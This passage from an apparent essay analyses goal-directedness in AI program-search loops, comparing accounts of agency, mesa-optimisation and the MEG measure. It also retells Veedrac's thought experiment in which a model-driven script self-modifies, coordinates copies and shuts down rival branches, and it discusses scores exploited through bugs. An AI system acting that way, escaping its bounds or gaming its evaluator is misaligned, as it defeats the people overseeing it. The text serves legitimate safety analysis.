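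The whole search loop clearly meets this definition, since it searches through programs and scores them with an evaluator. The selection rule alone is a doubtful case, because it compares candidates but gets them from the generator and their scores from the evaluator. The generator is also an unclear case, because a language model might plan internally or might only apply habits it learned in training, and we can't tell which from its outputs.

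Among the evolved programs, a priority function resembles a plant, which Hubinger and colleagues describe as carrying out heuristics that evolution selected, without trying to achieve anything. A search-mode program is more like a human, who plans and has goals that differ from evolution's. It searches through layouts or other constructions, and its objective is written in its code. In the matrix multiplication work, for example, that objective was the loss, not the outer score.

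Hubinger and colleagues call the outer process a base optimiser and an optimiser that it produces a mesa-optimiser. They worry mainly that the two may have different objectives. Suppose training rewards an agent for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. The agent may learn to reach doors or to reach red things, and nobody can tell which until it encounters a blue door. They reserve the term "mesa-optimisation" for cases in which a learned system searches because searching helps with some other task. Search mode doesn't quite fit this definition, because its users ask for programs that search, but the two objectives can still differ.

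Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, objects that the definition of Hubinger and colleagues covers only one of two kinds of optimisation. A selection process tries out options, gets feedback on each, and then returns one. A control process gets only one attempt, in a world that responds to its actions. A heat-seeking missile is a control process because it cannot fly ten routes and keep the best, so each correction affects its only flight. If it steers by a formula without searching, it has no goal under that definition, even though it follows its target.

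Best-of-n is a very simple form of selection. The job-scheduling program that Google evolved was one of many options in a selection process during the search. Once it runs in a data centre, it is a controller, because each job it places affects which machines are free for the next.

Selection and control also occur inside each other. Demski observes that a good search algorithm has to choose well what to try next, and that this is a control problem because each evaluation uses computing it cannot get back. This matters a great deal when AlphaEvolve uses 100 hours of computing on a single candidate. The distinction is also less clear in search mode, because each program has to improve on whatever layout the earlier programs left behind, whereas in Demski's typical selection process the quality of an option does not depend on earlier choices.

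Demski suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system, so one system can call for both. A co-author of the paper by Hubinger and colleagues agreed in a reply, and said they had focused on selection because a selector given a very different input will still choose whatever scores well on its objective, whereas a controller may stop working. The co-author had little confidence in this argument, and also conceded that the damage comes from behaviour and that the group had failed to find a good definition based on behaviour alone.

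### Agents that cannot succeed

Definitions based on structure allow for an agent that never achieves anything. *Unsuccessful agents*, a short note on the theory of agency, argues that an algorithm for maximising utility is still an agent in an environment where it cannot succeed. The algorithm might be cut off from all input and output, or unable to observe the things it values. The environment might be too complicated for the algorithm to model, or an adversary might work out what the agent is trying to achieve and do the opposite.

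Suppose a bug in a search loop makes the packing evaluator return 0.50 for every program. The generator still writes programs and the selection rule still compares them, but the packings no longer improve. On a structural account, the loop is still an agent if it was one before the bug. Under the intentional stance it probably is not, because assuming that it pursues larger sums no longer helps predict its behaviour.

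In principle, the structural view lets us recognise an agent before it has succeeded at anything, which would be useful if its success might be dangerous. But it is hard to say which structures count. A utility-maximising algorithm clearly qualifies, though it is hard to tell whether a language model with billions of weights does.

### Whether the system would adapt

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as something that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock is not an agent by this definition. It would not change to fit a wider pipe, so it was not trying to block the first one.

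The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. There is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. Choosing right therefore gives it a 70% chance of getting the cheese. If someone usually put the cheese on the left, a mouse that learned of this would choose left. It would also choose left if it learned that the ice usually carried it to the side it didn't choose. If both changed, right would again be the better choice.

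These responses show that the mouse is adapting, and two more tests show what it is adapting for. The first test removes the effects of a variable. If the mouse's position no longer affected its chance of getting cheese, the mouse would stop responding to changes in the ice, so position is only a means to the cheese. The second test removes the effects of the mouse's choice. If going left or right made no difference, the mouse would have no reason to respond to changes in where the cheese was. A variable counts as a goal if the system keeps responding to it in the first test and stops in the second.

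A thermostat on its own fails the test for goal-directedness because it does not adapt when its actions have different effects. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, because the policy no longer adapts.

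Like the training process, the whole search loop passes the test because it returns different programs if someone reverses the sign of the score. The test also helps identify the loop's goal. In the data-centre example, the score came from a simulator. If the real data centre changed and nobody updated the simulator, the search would keep producing the same kind of scheduler. The search is therefore directed at the simulated score, and only the larger system that includes Google's engineers is directed at the real data centre.

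The selection rule fails this test. If prompts containing low-scoring programs began to produce the best new programs, a rule that keeps the highest-scoring program would continue to do so, like the thermostat with the rewired heater. EvoX, which evolves its own selection rule, might change the rule in response. A finished scheduler or priority function also fails, because its code stays the same whatever happens.

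The level of detail in a system's description also affects what counts as an agent. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and the actor takes the action with the highest prediction. Described in detail, the system contains two agents: the critic, whose objective is accurate predictions, and the actor, whose objective is a high rating from the critic. Together they push the reward up, although neither has the reward itself as its objective. Kenton and colleagues show that a coarser description of the same system contains one agent that pursues the reward.

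A language model is harder to classify, because it can respond to information in its prompt. If AlphaEvolve's evaluator began to favour short programs, the scores in the prompt would reflect this, and the model might start writing shorter ones. We could describe that as a change of policy or as the same policy applied to a new prompt. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues criticise the causal test on this point, because it relies on a distinction that Kenton and colleagues do not define, between ordinary variables, such as where the cheese is today, and mechanisms, such as the rule that determines where it usually is. The test finds an agent in one drawing of the mouse example but none in another drawing of the same situation.

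### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with a numerical measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It formalises the intentional stance by calculating how much better we can predict a system's choices if we assume it has a particular goal.

Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can tell which. The mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The calculation starts with a causal model of three variables: the position of the cheese, the direction the mouse moves, and whether it gets the cheese. We then guess which variable is a decision and what goal it might serve. Here we guess that the decision is the direction and the goal is to maximise a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

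The next step is to predict how something with that goal would behave. A perfect mouse would always get the cheese, but a clumsy mouse can have a goal as well, so the calculation has to cover every level of skill. For each level of expected utility, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. This avoids building in assumptions about anything except the goal. For a single decision, these policies all have the softmax form

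$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s])}{\sum_{d'} \exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s])}$$

where *s* is what the system observes, *d* is an option and *U* is the utility. The number β represents skill. When β is 0, every option is equally likely, and as β grows, the best option's probability approaches 1. A negative β favours the worse options.

The final step picks the β that best predicts the real choices and compares its predictions with random guessing:

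$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(D \mid S) - \log \frac{1}{N}\right]$$

Here π is the system's actual policy and *N* is the number of options. The mouse's best fit is β = ln 2, which predicts it will move towards the cheese 80% of the time. The average log-probability of its moves is −0.50 under this prediction and −0.69 under a coin flip, so its MEG is 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would have an MEG of 1 bit, the maximum with two options.

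MEG does not depend on the units of utility, because doubling every utility halves the best β. MEG is zero for any outcome the system cannot influence. The gains in prediction add up across decisions, so MEG can be higher in problems with more decisions.

FunSearch's rule for choosing a parent program already has the softmax form, with β equal to 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature. For the two groups scoring 0.83 and 1.04, the rule's goal-directedness towards the chosen group's score is 0.008 bits at a temperature of 1 and 0.50 bits at a temperature of 0.1. FunSearch keeps lowering and resetting the temperature, so the rule repeatedly gains and loses goal-directedness by this measure.

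MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and gets +10 in the goal square at the top right, −10 on the cliff squares along the top row and −1 anywhere else. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it an extra square up. They calculated MEG first with the true reward, and then by using a small neural network to search for the reward that best explained the agent's behaviour.

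In the first experiment, the agent followed the best policy but sometimes moved at random. As the share of random moves rose from 10% to 90%, MEG fell from 2.4 to 0.008 for the true reward and from 26.1 to 0.09 for the best-fitting reward. The large gap at 10% probably arises because a softmax policy predicts that costly mistakes are rare, but random moves take the agent towards the cliff as often as in any other direction.

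The second experiment always used the best policy but made the task easier by adding goal squares.

| Goal squares | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best-fitting reward |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues report that MEG for the true reward falls as the task gets easier, because more policies then do well and success is weaker evidence of a goal. It falls clearly up to three squares, then rises slightly at four. MEG for the best-fitting reward stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a reward for those squares alone predicts its path better than the true reward does. In the first row, the best-fitting reward has a lower MEG than the true one. This can happen because the network's training may stop before it finds the best explanation, so the MEG values it produces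 are only lower bounds.

### A one-line rule with the maximum score

Suppose a selection rule receives four candidates in random order, with scores of 0.50, 0.83, 1.04 and 1.10, and always keeps the best. The decision is which candidate to keep, and the utility is that candidate's score. If we predict the rule's choice with β = 1, the best candidate gets a probability of 31%, a gain of 0.30 bits over random guessing. With β = 10, the probability is 62% and the gain is 1.31 bits. With β = 100, the probability is 99.8% and the gain is almost exactly 2 bits.

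As β grows without limit, the prediction becomes certain and the gain reaches log 4, or 2 bits, which is the maximum with four options. A single line of code therefore has the highest possible goal-directedness for this decision. This agrees with a proof by MacDermott and colleagues that a policy reaches the maximum if it is the only optimal one.

The 2 bits depend on the best candidate being unique. If two candidates always tied for first place and the rule kept whichever came first in the list, knowing the goal would not be enough to predict which of the two the rule would keep, and MEG would be only 1 bit. A rule that always kept the worst candidate would also get 2 bits. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistently doing badly is no more likely to be an accident than consistently doing well. For anyone who wants to tell the two apart, they suggest putting a minus sign on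 the score when the rule does badly.

The rule's optimisation power is also 2 bits, since a random choice among the four would do as well a quarter of the time. For any system that does better than random guessing, MEG cannot exceed the system's average optimisation power relative to a random choice. This is because a softmax policy with positive β gives the candidate the rule kept no more probability than any other candidate that is at least as good. If three candidates are at least as good as the kept one, counting itself, its probability can be at most 1/3.

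The rule's 2 bits is a low score, but the rule has far less opportunity to show a goal than a chess program does. Over a thousand separate choices of this kind, the same code would score 2,000 bits. A high MEG shows that a goal summarises a system's choices well, but not that anything inside the system represents the goal or plans for it.

The result also depends heavily on the choice of goal. Suppose that keeping the second-best candidate is as likely to lead to the best final packing as keeping the best one, because it adds variety to the store. With the final packing as the goal, the rule's MEG falls from 2 bits to 1. MacDermott and colleagues prove more generally that if a decision affects a distant outcome only through certain nearer ones, it is at least as goal-directed towards the nearer outcomes as towards the distant one.

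MEG also depends on the situations in which someone observes the system. If the best candidate always came fourth in the list, a rule that kept the fourth candidate whatever its score would also get 2 bits. Shuffling the list would reduce that rule's MEG to zero. MacDermott and colleagues suggest combining MEG with interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues, which should help separate real goals from accidental ones.

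MEG is very different for the generator and the loop. In the earlier example, a random program has a 2⁻⁶⁰ chance of being good and a program from the model has a 2⁻¹⁰ chance. If the utility is 1 for a good program and 0 for any other, a loop that reliably returns a good program has a MEG of 60 bits. The model by itself has about 0.05 bits, because more than 99.9% of its programs are not good. It still supplies 50 of the 60 bits of optimisation power, so part of a system can provide most of the optimisation power behind an outcome and show almost no goal-directedness towards it.

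### A simpler measure

MEG can be very hard to compute for large systems because it requires running many policies in the environment. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) propose a measure that takes less computation. It compares two ways a policy might have arisen. The first is to pick a policy at random, and the second is to pick a reward function at random and then find a policy that is nearly optimal for it. A policy's goal-directedness is its probability under the second method divided by its probability under the first. To estimate this ratio, they train a classifier on examples of both. If the classifier assigns a 90% probability to a policy having come from the second method, the estimated ratio is 9.

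The one-line selection rule also scores highly on this measure. Four candidates with different scores can appear in 24 orders, so there are 4²⁴, or 2⁴⁸, possible policies for choosing which position to keep in each order. A random policy has a 2⁻⁴⁸ chance of always keeping the best candidate. If the random reward functions depend only on a candidate's rank, a quarter of them favour the best, so the ratio is 2⁴⁶. A rule that always kept the first candidate in the list would have a ratio of zero, because no such reward function makes it optimal.

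Xu and Rivera first tested their method on 10,000 small random environments with ten states and four actions. They found optimal policies for half of them and used random policies for the rest. The most informative feature was whether a policy chose actions that left the state unchanged. Optimal policies tended to avoid such actions.

They then trained some copies of LLaMA-2-7B, an open language model from Meta, on every token of a set of mathematics answers, and others on only one randomly chosen token per answer. They treated the one-token training as similar to a sparse reward, one that a system receives in only a few situations, which they expect to encourage planning ahead. A classifier that read the models' internal activations could tell the two kinds of model apart, even when the models had trained on a different set of problems. It placed models trained on ten tokens per answer between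 the other two.

The second experiment is weak evidence about goals. It shows that training on one token per answer leaves a recognisable trace, but a model trained this way may have no more of a goal than one trained on every token. The link to goals depends on an analogy with sparse rewards.

### Whether anyone can measure it objectively

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that neither behaviour nor internal states can provide an objective measure of goal-directedness. One reason it gives is that the same behaviour fits many goals, depending on how finely they are described. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and adding more detail produces any number of further goals. Examining internal states may not help, because different systems can pursue the same goal in quite different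 ways. A goal may also lie partly outside the system, as with a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow.

Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that MEG gives odd results when behaviour makes no difference. If there is no cheese, every strategy is equally good, so a mouse that moves at random appears to be optimal. MEG is zero in this case, because when every policy has the same expected utility, the only prediction available is a random one. They acknowledge this but point out that zero is also the highest value any mouse could get there. That seems harmless, since a mouse's movements can't provide evidence that it wants cheese if they don't affect whether it gets any.

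The objection about several agents is more serious. When two mice each respond to the other's decisions, the causal diagram contains a cycle and the standard calculation fails. Methods from game theory can handle some of these cases, but the amount of computing they need grows exponentially. Search loops partly avoid the problem because their parts take turns. The programs kept in one round affect the next round's prompts, so a diagram with separate variables for each round has no cycles, though it may still be far too large to compute with.

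To test whether networks store goals in a readable form, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks. They then trained other classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, and these did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded in the weights, but the experiment shows only that these classifiers could not read the information. The weights determine everything a network does, so if the two tasks require different answers, running a network on examples of both would reveal which task it had learned. The experiment also used weights, whereas Xu and Rivera used activations.

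The best reply to the main argument is that a measurement can depend on a choice without being arbitrary. Two people who agree on the four candidates and the score will both calculate 2 bits. MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a chosen set of variables provides, and warn that a poor choice can hide a goal or create a trivial one. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings, but would prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations.

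Program search is relatively well suited to studying a system's goal, because the evaluator is written in code and gives an obvious first candidate. Researchers can also change the evaluator and run the search again. But specifying the goal precisely becomes a problem again once the score and the intended objective differ. "Pack the circles well" and "get a high number from this code" predict the same behaviour until the search finds a layout that scores highly through a bug, so earlier evidence cannot distinguish between them.

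The verdicts below come from applying these accounts' definitions to the parts of program search, although none of the accounts was designed for it. The verdicts are most consistent for the whole loop, which fits the distributed-optimiser interpretation, and least consistent for the selection rule.

| Account | Generator | Selection rule | Whole loop | Evolved program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | More plausible for AlphaEvolve than for FunSearch | No, its code predicts it just as well | Yes | Only if the code is hard to follow |
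| Selection and control (Demski) | Control, when it writes one program without trying alternatives | Selection, in a very simple form | Selection, with control over what to try next | Selection for a search program, control for a scheduler |
| Internal search (Hubinger and colleagues) | Unknown without looking inside | Doubtful on its own | Yes | Yes for a search program, no for a simple heuristic |
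| Structure without success (*Unsuccessful agents*) | Unknown | Probably not | Yes if its structure counts, even with a broken evaluator | Possibly for a search program |
| Causal test (Kenton and colleagues) | Not with a fixed policy, unclear if it adapts through its prompt | No | Yes, towards the score | Generally no, once its code is fixed |
| MEG (MacDermott and colleagues) | Low if most of its programs fail | Maximum, if it always keeps a unique best | High, if it reliably finds rare, high-scoring programs | Depends on its behaviour and the chosen goal |
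| Policy-sampling ratio (Xu and Rivera) | Not tested on program search | Very high | Not tested on program search | Not tested on program search |
| Observer-dependence (Rajcic and Søgaard) | No objective answer | No objective answer | No objective answer | No objective answer |

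## Whether the optimiser is the whole loop or one of its parts

Most accounts of goal-directedness agree that the whole search loop pursues something, but they disagree about its parts. According to the distributed-optimiser interpretation, the loop as a whole optimises although no single part of it pursues the outcome. This view has no founding text under that name. The argument below combines premises from several authors who did not combine them this way themselves.

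### What the parts do alone and together

High scores come reliably only from combining generation with evaluation and selection. In the first round of the packing example, the model wrote one invalid layout and one that scored 0.83. If it had then stopped writing, the evaluator and selection rule could have kept measuring and sorting those two programs, but the best score would have stayed at 0.83, because a selection rule can't return anything better than the best candidate it receives. Generation alone isn't enough either, because without scores nobody could tell which of the million or so programs from FunSearch's model to keep.

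The whole loop counts as an optimiser by Flint's test of recovery from disturbance, if its target is broad enough. It also passes the causal test of Kenton and colleagues, which a fixed selection rule fails.

The argument also depends on the idea that a system can have a goal that none of its parts has. The philosopher Ernest Nagel's 1977 account allows this. As Okasha (2022) explains in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Nagel held that a system is goal-directed because of how its parts are organised. Such a system can reach its goal by different routes and from different starting points, and it makes internal adjustments to compensate for disturbances. One of his examples is the human body, which keeps the water content of the blood at about 90%. The packing loop fits this description fairly well, because it discarded a program very close to its final answer and still reached that answer by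 another route.

The biologist Ernst Mayr's view would instead place the goal in one part of the loop. He held that a process is goal-directed if a pre-existing program encodes its endpoint, as DNA does for the development of an embryo. In a search loop, the obvious counterpart is the evaluator. Nagel objected that observers recognise goal-directed behaviour without seeing such a program. Okasha finds this unconvincing, because how we recognise goal-directedness is separate from what makes a process goal-directed. In program search, we can both read the evaluator and watch the scores. Mayr's account still fits imperfectly, since the packing evaluator ranks layouts without specifying an endpoint, and the search usually stops when its computing budget runs out.

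Mayr's view does draw attention to how unequal the parts are. With a different language model, the loop would still search for good packings, though perhaps more slowly. Replacing the evaluator would make it search for something else. The language model largely determines how far the search can get, but nearly all of the loop's direction comes from the evaluator. The whole loop can still be the optimiser despite this imbalance.

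The code of the parts, and the order in which they pass programs to one another, fully account for what the loop does. The distributed-optimiser interpretation therefore doesn't require the loop to have any power beyond its parts. Nor does it depend on the claim, made by some biologists, that neither physiological mechanisms nor natural selection can explain the agency of organisms. *Biological agency*, a sceptical paper, calls that claim theoretically unsound.

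### The comparison with natural selection

Okasha denies that evolution has a goal, but accepts that the organisms it produces behave in goal-directed ways. Program search also combines variation with selection. If Okasha's distinction applies to it too, then it is a mistake to interpret the whole loop as a distributed optimiser with a goal, because only the programs it produces can be goal-directed.

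Okasha developed this distinction in a 2018 book, *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. According to Wilson's review, Okasha considers it reasonable to treat a cactus as an agent that is trying to survive, with its spines as a strategy against animals that would eat it. Treating natural selection itself as an agent often leads to confusion, partly because no general theorem shows that natural selection maximises fitness, an organism's success in surviving and reproducing. The models in which it does rely on restrictive assumptions.

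Unlike natural selection, program search has a separate evaluator. The packing evaluator exists before the search starts and applies the same test in every round, whereas what counts as fit in nature can change as the environment and other organisms change. If the evaluator always gives the same program the same score, and the store never discards its best program, the best score can never fall, though it may stop rising well short of the maximum. Natural selection offers no such guarantee. Program search is closer to cattle breeding in which the breeder always breeds from the cows that give the most milk. Novelty search is more like natural selection, because the value of a behaviour depends on what the other robots have already done.

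Okasha also argues that an evolved thing must have what he calls unity of purpose to be treated as an agent, meaning that its traits must have evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal. Organisms usually meet this condition, but groups of animals often do not, because their members have interests of their own. Even organisms can partly fail it. In some flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, stop the plant from producing pollen. This helps those genes to spread but does not benefit the plant.

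FunSearch has considerable unity in this sense, since no part of it has an aim that competes with raising the score. Newer designs may have less. In AgenticEvolve, a persistent language-model agent runs each island and could in principle favour its own island over the final result. Wilson doubts that the condition can settle many cases, because people have conflicting aims too and we still treat them as agents. If unity is a matter of degree, the case for treating a loop as one optimiser is stronger for some loops than for others.

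The review's second criticism gives a more useful test. Wilson argues that we should move from the organism to the gene, or up to the group, only when the explanation needs it, and not just because we can describe the same events at another level. For example, some worker fire ants kill queens that carry a different version of a particular gene, which biologists can describe as a gene eliminating its competitor or as ants attacking queens. FunSearch passes Wilson's test because a description of its model, evaluator or selection rule alone would not lead anyone to expect larger and larger cap sets. If a model wrote an excellent program at the first attempt, we could explain the result without moving to the level of the loop.

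### Bounded services

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 2019 that highly capable AI could consist of many services, each with a bounded task, instead of one agent with broad goals. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, a review of philosophical arguments about advanced AI, takes this model to suggest that such AI need not be an agent or seek power by default, though there may be pressures in that direction.

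FunSearch supports Drexler's proposal on a small scale, because it shows that the parts of a search loop can produce new mathematics without any of them having to plan the discovery. But if the distributed-optimiser interpretation is right, inspecting each service separately is not enough to show what the whole system optimises. A service that writes programs and a service that scores them may each be harmless and easy to understand. Once someone feeds the scores back into the prompts, the two services together search persistently for programs that score highly, so someone also has to check the bounds on that search.

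### Three objections to the interpretation

A programmer wrote the goal down as a score before the search began. One could object that the goal therefore isn't distributed across the loop, but the score can't produce solutions without a search. The loop also optimises the score as written, even where it differs from what the programmer wanted.

Biologists similarly distinguish the goal of a behaviour from its function. The philosopher Larry Wright gave the example of freshwater plankton that move up and down each day and so keep the light around them roughly constant. Experimenters can identify constant light as the goal by testing how the plankton respond to artificial lamps. The function is the benefit that explains why the behaviour evolved. Wright thought this was a steady supply of oxygen, while Okasha thinks it is more likely something like avoiding predators. In the same way, the goal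 of the packing loop is a high number from the evaluator, and its function is to find good packings for the programmer, who has both in mind although the loop contains only the number.

The view that the whole loop is the optimiser is harder to defend when the language model is strong. In the earlier example, selection supplied 10 of the 60 bits of optimisation. If half of the model's programs were good, selection would supply only one bit and the model the other 59. The loop would still be more reliable than a single call to the model, but it would be odd to insist that the whole loop was the optimiser when the model supplied nearly all of the optimisation.

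The model may propose good programs simply because training made them more likely, in which case most of the optimisation happened before the search began. Alternatively, it may consider several designs in its own text, reject the weaker ones and return the best, which amounts to a small search inside a single proposal. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, can do this many times before the evaluator receives anything. Whether the whole loop is the optimiser is therefore partly an empirical question. The case for it is stronger where the loop does much better than the same model given the same number of calls and no feedback. Controlled experiments on program search try to measure this difference.

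AlphaEvolve's search mode, in which the candidates are search programs, is a partial counterexample to the view that only the whole loop optimises for the outcome. A circle-packing program of this kind increases the same sum of radii that the outer evaluator measures, so a single part of the system does optimise for the outcome, at least while it runs. However, reaching the final packing may take a long succession of such programs. The matrix multiplication work fits the view better, because its programs minimised a loss that differed from the outer score.

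The interpretation fits FunSearch closely. It fits less well as the model becomes stronger or the candidates do more of their own searching, and such systems are more accurately described as several optimisers, one inside another.

### Veedrac's argument

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (Veedrac, 2022) comes close to the distributed view in a story about a language model. The model has no wants or memory, and it can do the equivalent of only about ten seconds of human thought at a time. A user asks it for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it recommends buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short script that prompts it for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each one, and runs all the code.

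The user reads the script and decides not to run it. Veedrac imagines what might happen if the user ran it. The script might crash, or it might just place a lot of orders. But one call to the model might return a suggestion to measure the remaining time and pass it to later calls. Other calls might rewrite the script so that its copies can examine and modify one another. Eventually one branch starts to record its results in a database, which makes it much better coordinated than the rest, and it shuts the others down. The model is no smarter than it was at the start, but the system, in Veedrac's words, "is evolving around the model".

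The original script resembles a search loop that has a generator but lacks most of the other parts. It tries every idea once and doesn't use the results. The database gives it a store, and prompts that summarise and criticise earlier results give it a rough evaluator. With both, the script can keep what works and build on it, which the model could not do alone.

The story's argument starts from the claim that training makes a model good at producing effective answers. If a question is broad enough, some of the most effective answers are programs or plans that act as agents. A sufficiently capable model will therefore eventually produce one, even if it has no goal of becoming an agent or creating one. The agent can be crude, because it only has to keep calling the model and acting on the replies. In the title, the tiger is the ability to find very effective answers, and agents are only the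 means by which it does harm.

A ban on agents would therefore not help much. When the user in the story forbids the model to call itself, the model suggests calling a different one. When the user asks only for advice on running a paperclip factory, the advice leads to self-replicating machines that could kill everyone.

The story is a thought experiment, and much of it depends on how good the model's answers are. Veedrac accepts that nothing in training selected for answers so far beyond the training data, and attributes them to a small amount of general ability that training left behind. One commenter on the essay called general optimality a fake concept, because no program can compress every possible book. Veedrac replied that this matters only if observations are unrelated. That is a fair answer, and the no-free-lunch theorem allows it, but it shows only that general ability can exist.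 A model might have some of it and still fail to write scripts that coordinate thousands of copies.

Another reader questioned the limit of ten seconds' thought. A model can write intermediate steps into its prompt and read them back, so a few pages of text are enough for it to revise a plan several times. Veedrac answered that training on ordinary text would not encourage this behaviour. That answer is much weaker now, because the training of reasoning models does encourage it. This makes the danger in the story more plausible, but the danger may no longer depend on a system evolving around the model if the model can plan at length itself.

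A third reader took the story to be about a weak optimiser that accidentally produces a stronger one, whose goals may differ. Search mode has the same structure on a small scale, because an outer search produces programs that optimise for their own objectives. The reader also suggested that optimality and agency might be the same thing. Veedrac disagreed, pointing out that a nuclear weapon is highly optimised for what it does but is not an agent.

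### Whether agency and optimisation power are independent

The sharpest dispute in the comments began when a reader summarised the essay as saying that agency is "orthogonal" to optimisation power, meaning that a system can have a lot of either with very little of the other. Veedrac called the summary a reasonable takeaway.

A critic in the same discussion replied that the claim was clearly false under any reasonable definition of the two terms. The critic argued that carrying out a plan requires thinking along the way, so it is misleading to imagine a system that works out every step first and needs agency only to execute them. The critic also thought the essay read more like a story than an argument.

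Veedrac answered that the model produces one action at a time, in response to what has happened so far, so the story doesn't assume a complete plan. In this account, optimisation power is the ability to think of a good next action, and agency is mostly taking that action or wanting someone to take it. Veedrac conceded that a system with no interest in affecting the world will be less ready to optimise it. The critic admitted not having read the essay very carefully but maintained that the objection still applied to this version of the claim.

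Program search gives each side some support. The generator in the earlier example supplied most of the optimisation power but showed almost no goal-directedness, so the two properties are distinct. In practice, though, they are not independent. Feedback can add far more optimisation than the same number of independent samples, so a system that can act, observe the result and try again may get much further than one that can only make suggestions.

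*Agents are dangerous*, an essay on the theory of agency, argues that agents are more likely to be dangerous than optimisation alone, because an agent that can search for ways to achieve almost anything is limited only by its model of the world and can give itself more optimisation power. Veedrac's counterexample is a dog, an agent with goals that is not especially dangerous. The two positions are closer than they appear, because a dog has a limited model of the world and few ways to become more powerful. Both make the danger depend on how much of the world a search can affect.

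### What limits a loop's reach

A reader of Veedrac's essay observed that many highly optimised results are harmless. A very precise measurement of a piece of wood, for example, is just a number on paper. Veedrac agreed, but argued that the measurement is harmless because the domain leaves little room for anything else. A program that finds the root of an equation is safe for the same reason. But optimising a baseball for speed without limit would be a disaster, because the domain includes everything one could do to a baseball.

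The size of a search loop's domain depends first on what its candidates can express. A priority function for cap sets can only assign numbers to points, while a script with internet access can send messages, spend money or start other programs. The subject of the search doesn't reliably show how large the domain is, because even a packing program, if written in an ordinary programming language, can delete files or contact other computers unless the evaluator runs it in an isolated environment. When a reader asked how one branch in Veedrac's story could shut down the others, Veedrac explained that they all ran with the same permissions, so an ordinary command would be enough.

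What the evaluator observes also limits the search. The packing evaluator receives the positions and radii of the circles. If a program also filled the hard disk with useless files, its score would be the same, so selection would neither favour nor remove it. An evaluator that observes very little therefore does not direct the search towards effects outside what it observes, but it also gives the loop no way to avoid harmful side effects. If these happen to accompany high scores, selection will preserve them.

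The remaining limit depends on whether results affect later rounds. They don't in best-of-n, but in an evolutionary loop, later programs can build on a trick from an earlier one. Results can also carry over outside the store if one candidate changes the conditions in which the next one runs.

Circle packing is narrow in most of these respects. Its candidates need only return a list of circles, and its evaluator checks only those circles. If the evaluator isolates each program, results affect later rounds only through stored programs and layouts. If a run goes badly, someone can delete it and start again.

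Suppose instead that a loop plans the marketing of an online shop. Each candidate is a plan for one week, and software carries it out. The evaluator counts the week's orders, and the next prompt contains the best plans so far. The shop normally gets 100 orders a week. Under the first plan, the software emails a discount to every customer, and the shop gets 120 orders. Under the second, it sends the email every day, and the shop gets 150, so the loop keeps that plan and tries it again. By then many customers have blocked the shop's address, and the shop gets only 90 orders.

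The selection rule and the language model could be the same as in the packing loop, but this search can affect much more, because its candidates can do anything the marketing software can do. The evaluator counts orders but not customers' annoyance, which affects the score only later. The stored score of 150 is out of date within a week, whereas the sum of the radii in a given layout never changes. Deleting the stored plan does not bring back the customers it drove away. In Demski's terms, much of the search has become control, because each attempt changes the only world in which the next can be tried.

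Acting in the world also makes selection slow. The shop can test 52 plans a year, which would give a little under 6 bits of optimisation if the plans were independent and conditions stayed the same. A packing loop can test that many layouts in well under a second. To search harder, the marketing loop would need to run in many shops at once, use a simulator instead of real customers, or have a model whose plans were good to begin with. With such a model, most of the optimisation would happen before the shop sent its first email, and the rest of the loop would mainly carry out the model's plans.

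## Why strong search on an imperfect score goes wrong

The owner of the online shop wanted a healthy business, and a week's orders were a reasonable guide to that until the loop began choosing plans by them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once someone uses them for control.

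In this form, the law doesn't explain why a measure would fail or how badly. Both depend on the kind of error in the score.

### Four ways a score can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising an imperfect score can go wrong. The simplest is regressional Goodhart, in which the score is the true value plus noise, and no inexact measure can avoid it. Suppose an evaluator times each program on a shared computer, where other people's jobs sometimes slow the program down. The program with the best time is probably fast, but it probably also ran at a quiet moment, so it will usually be slower next time.

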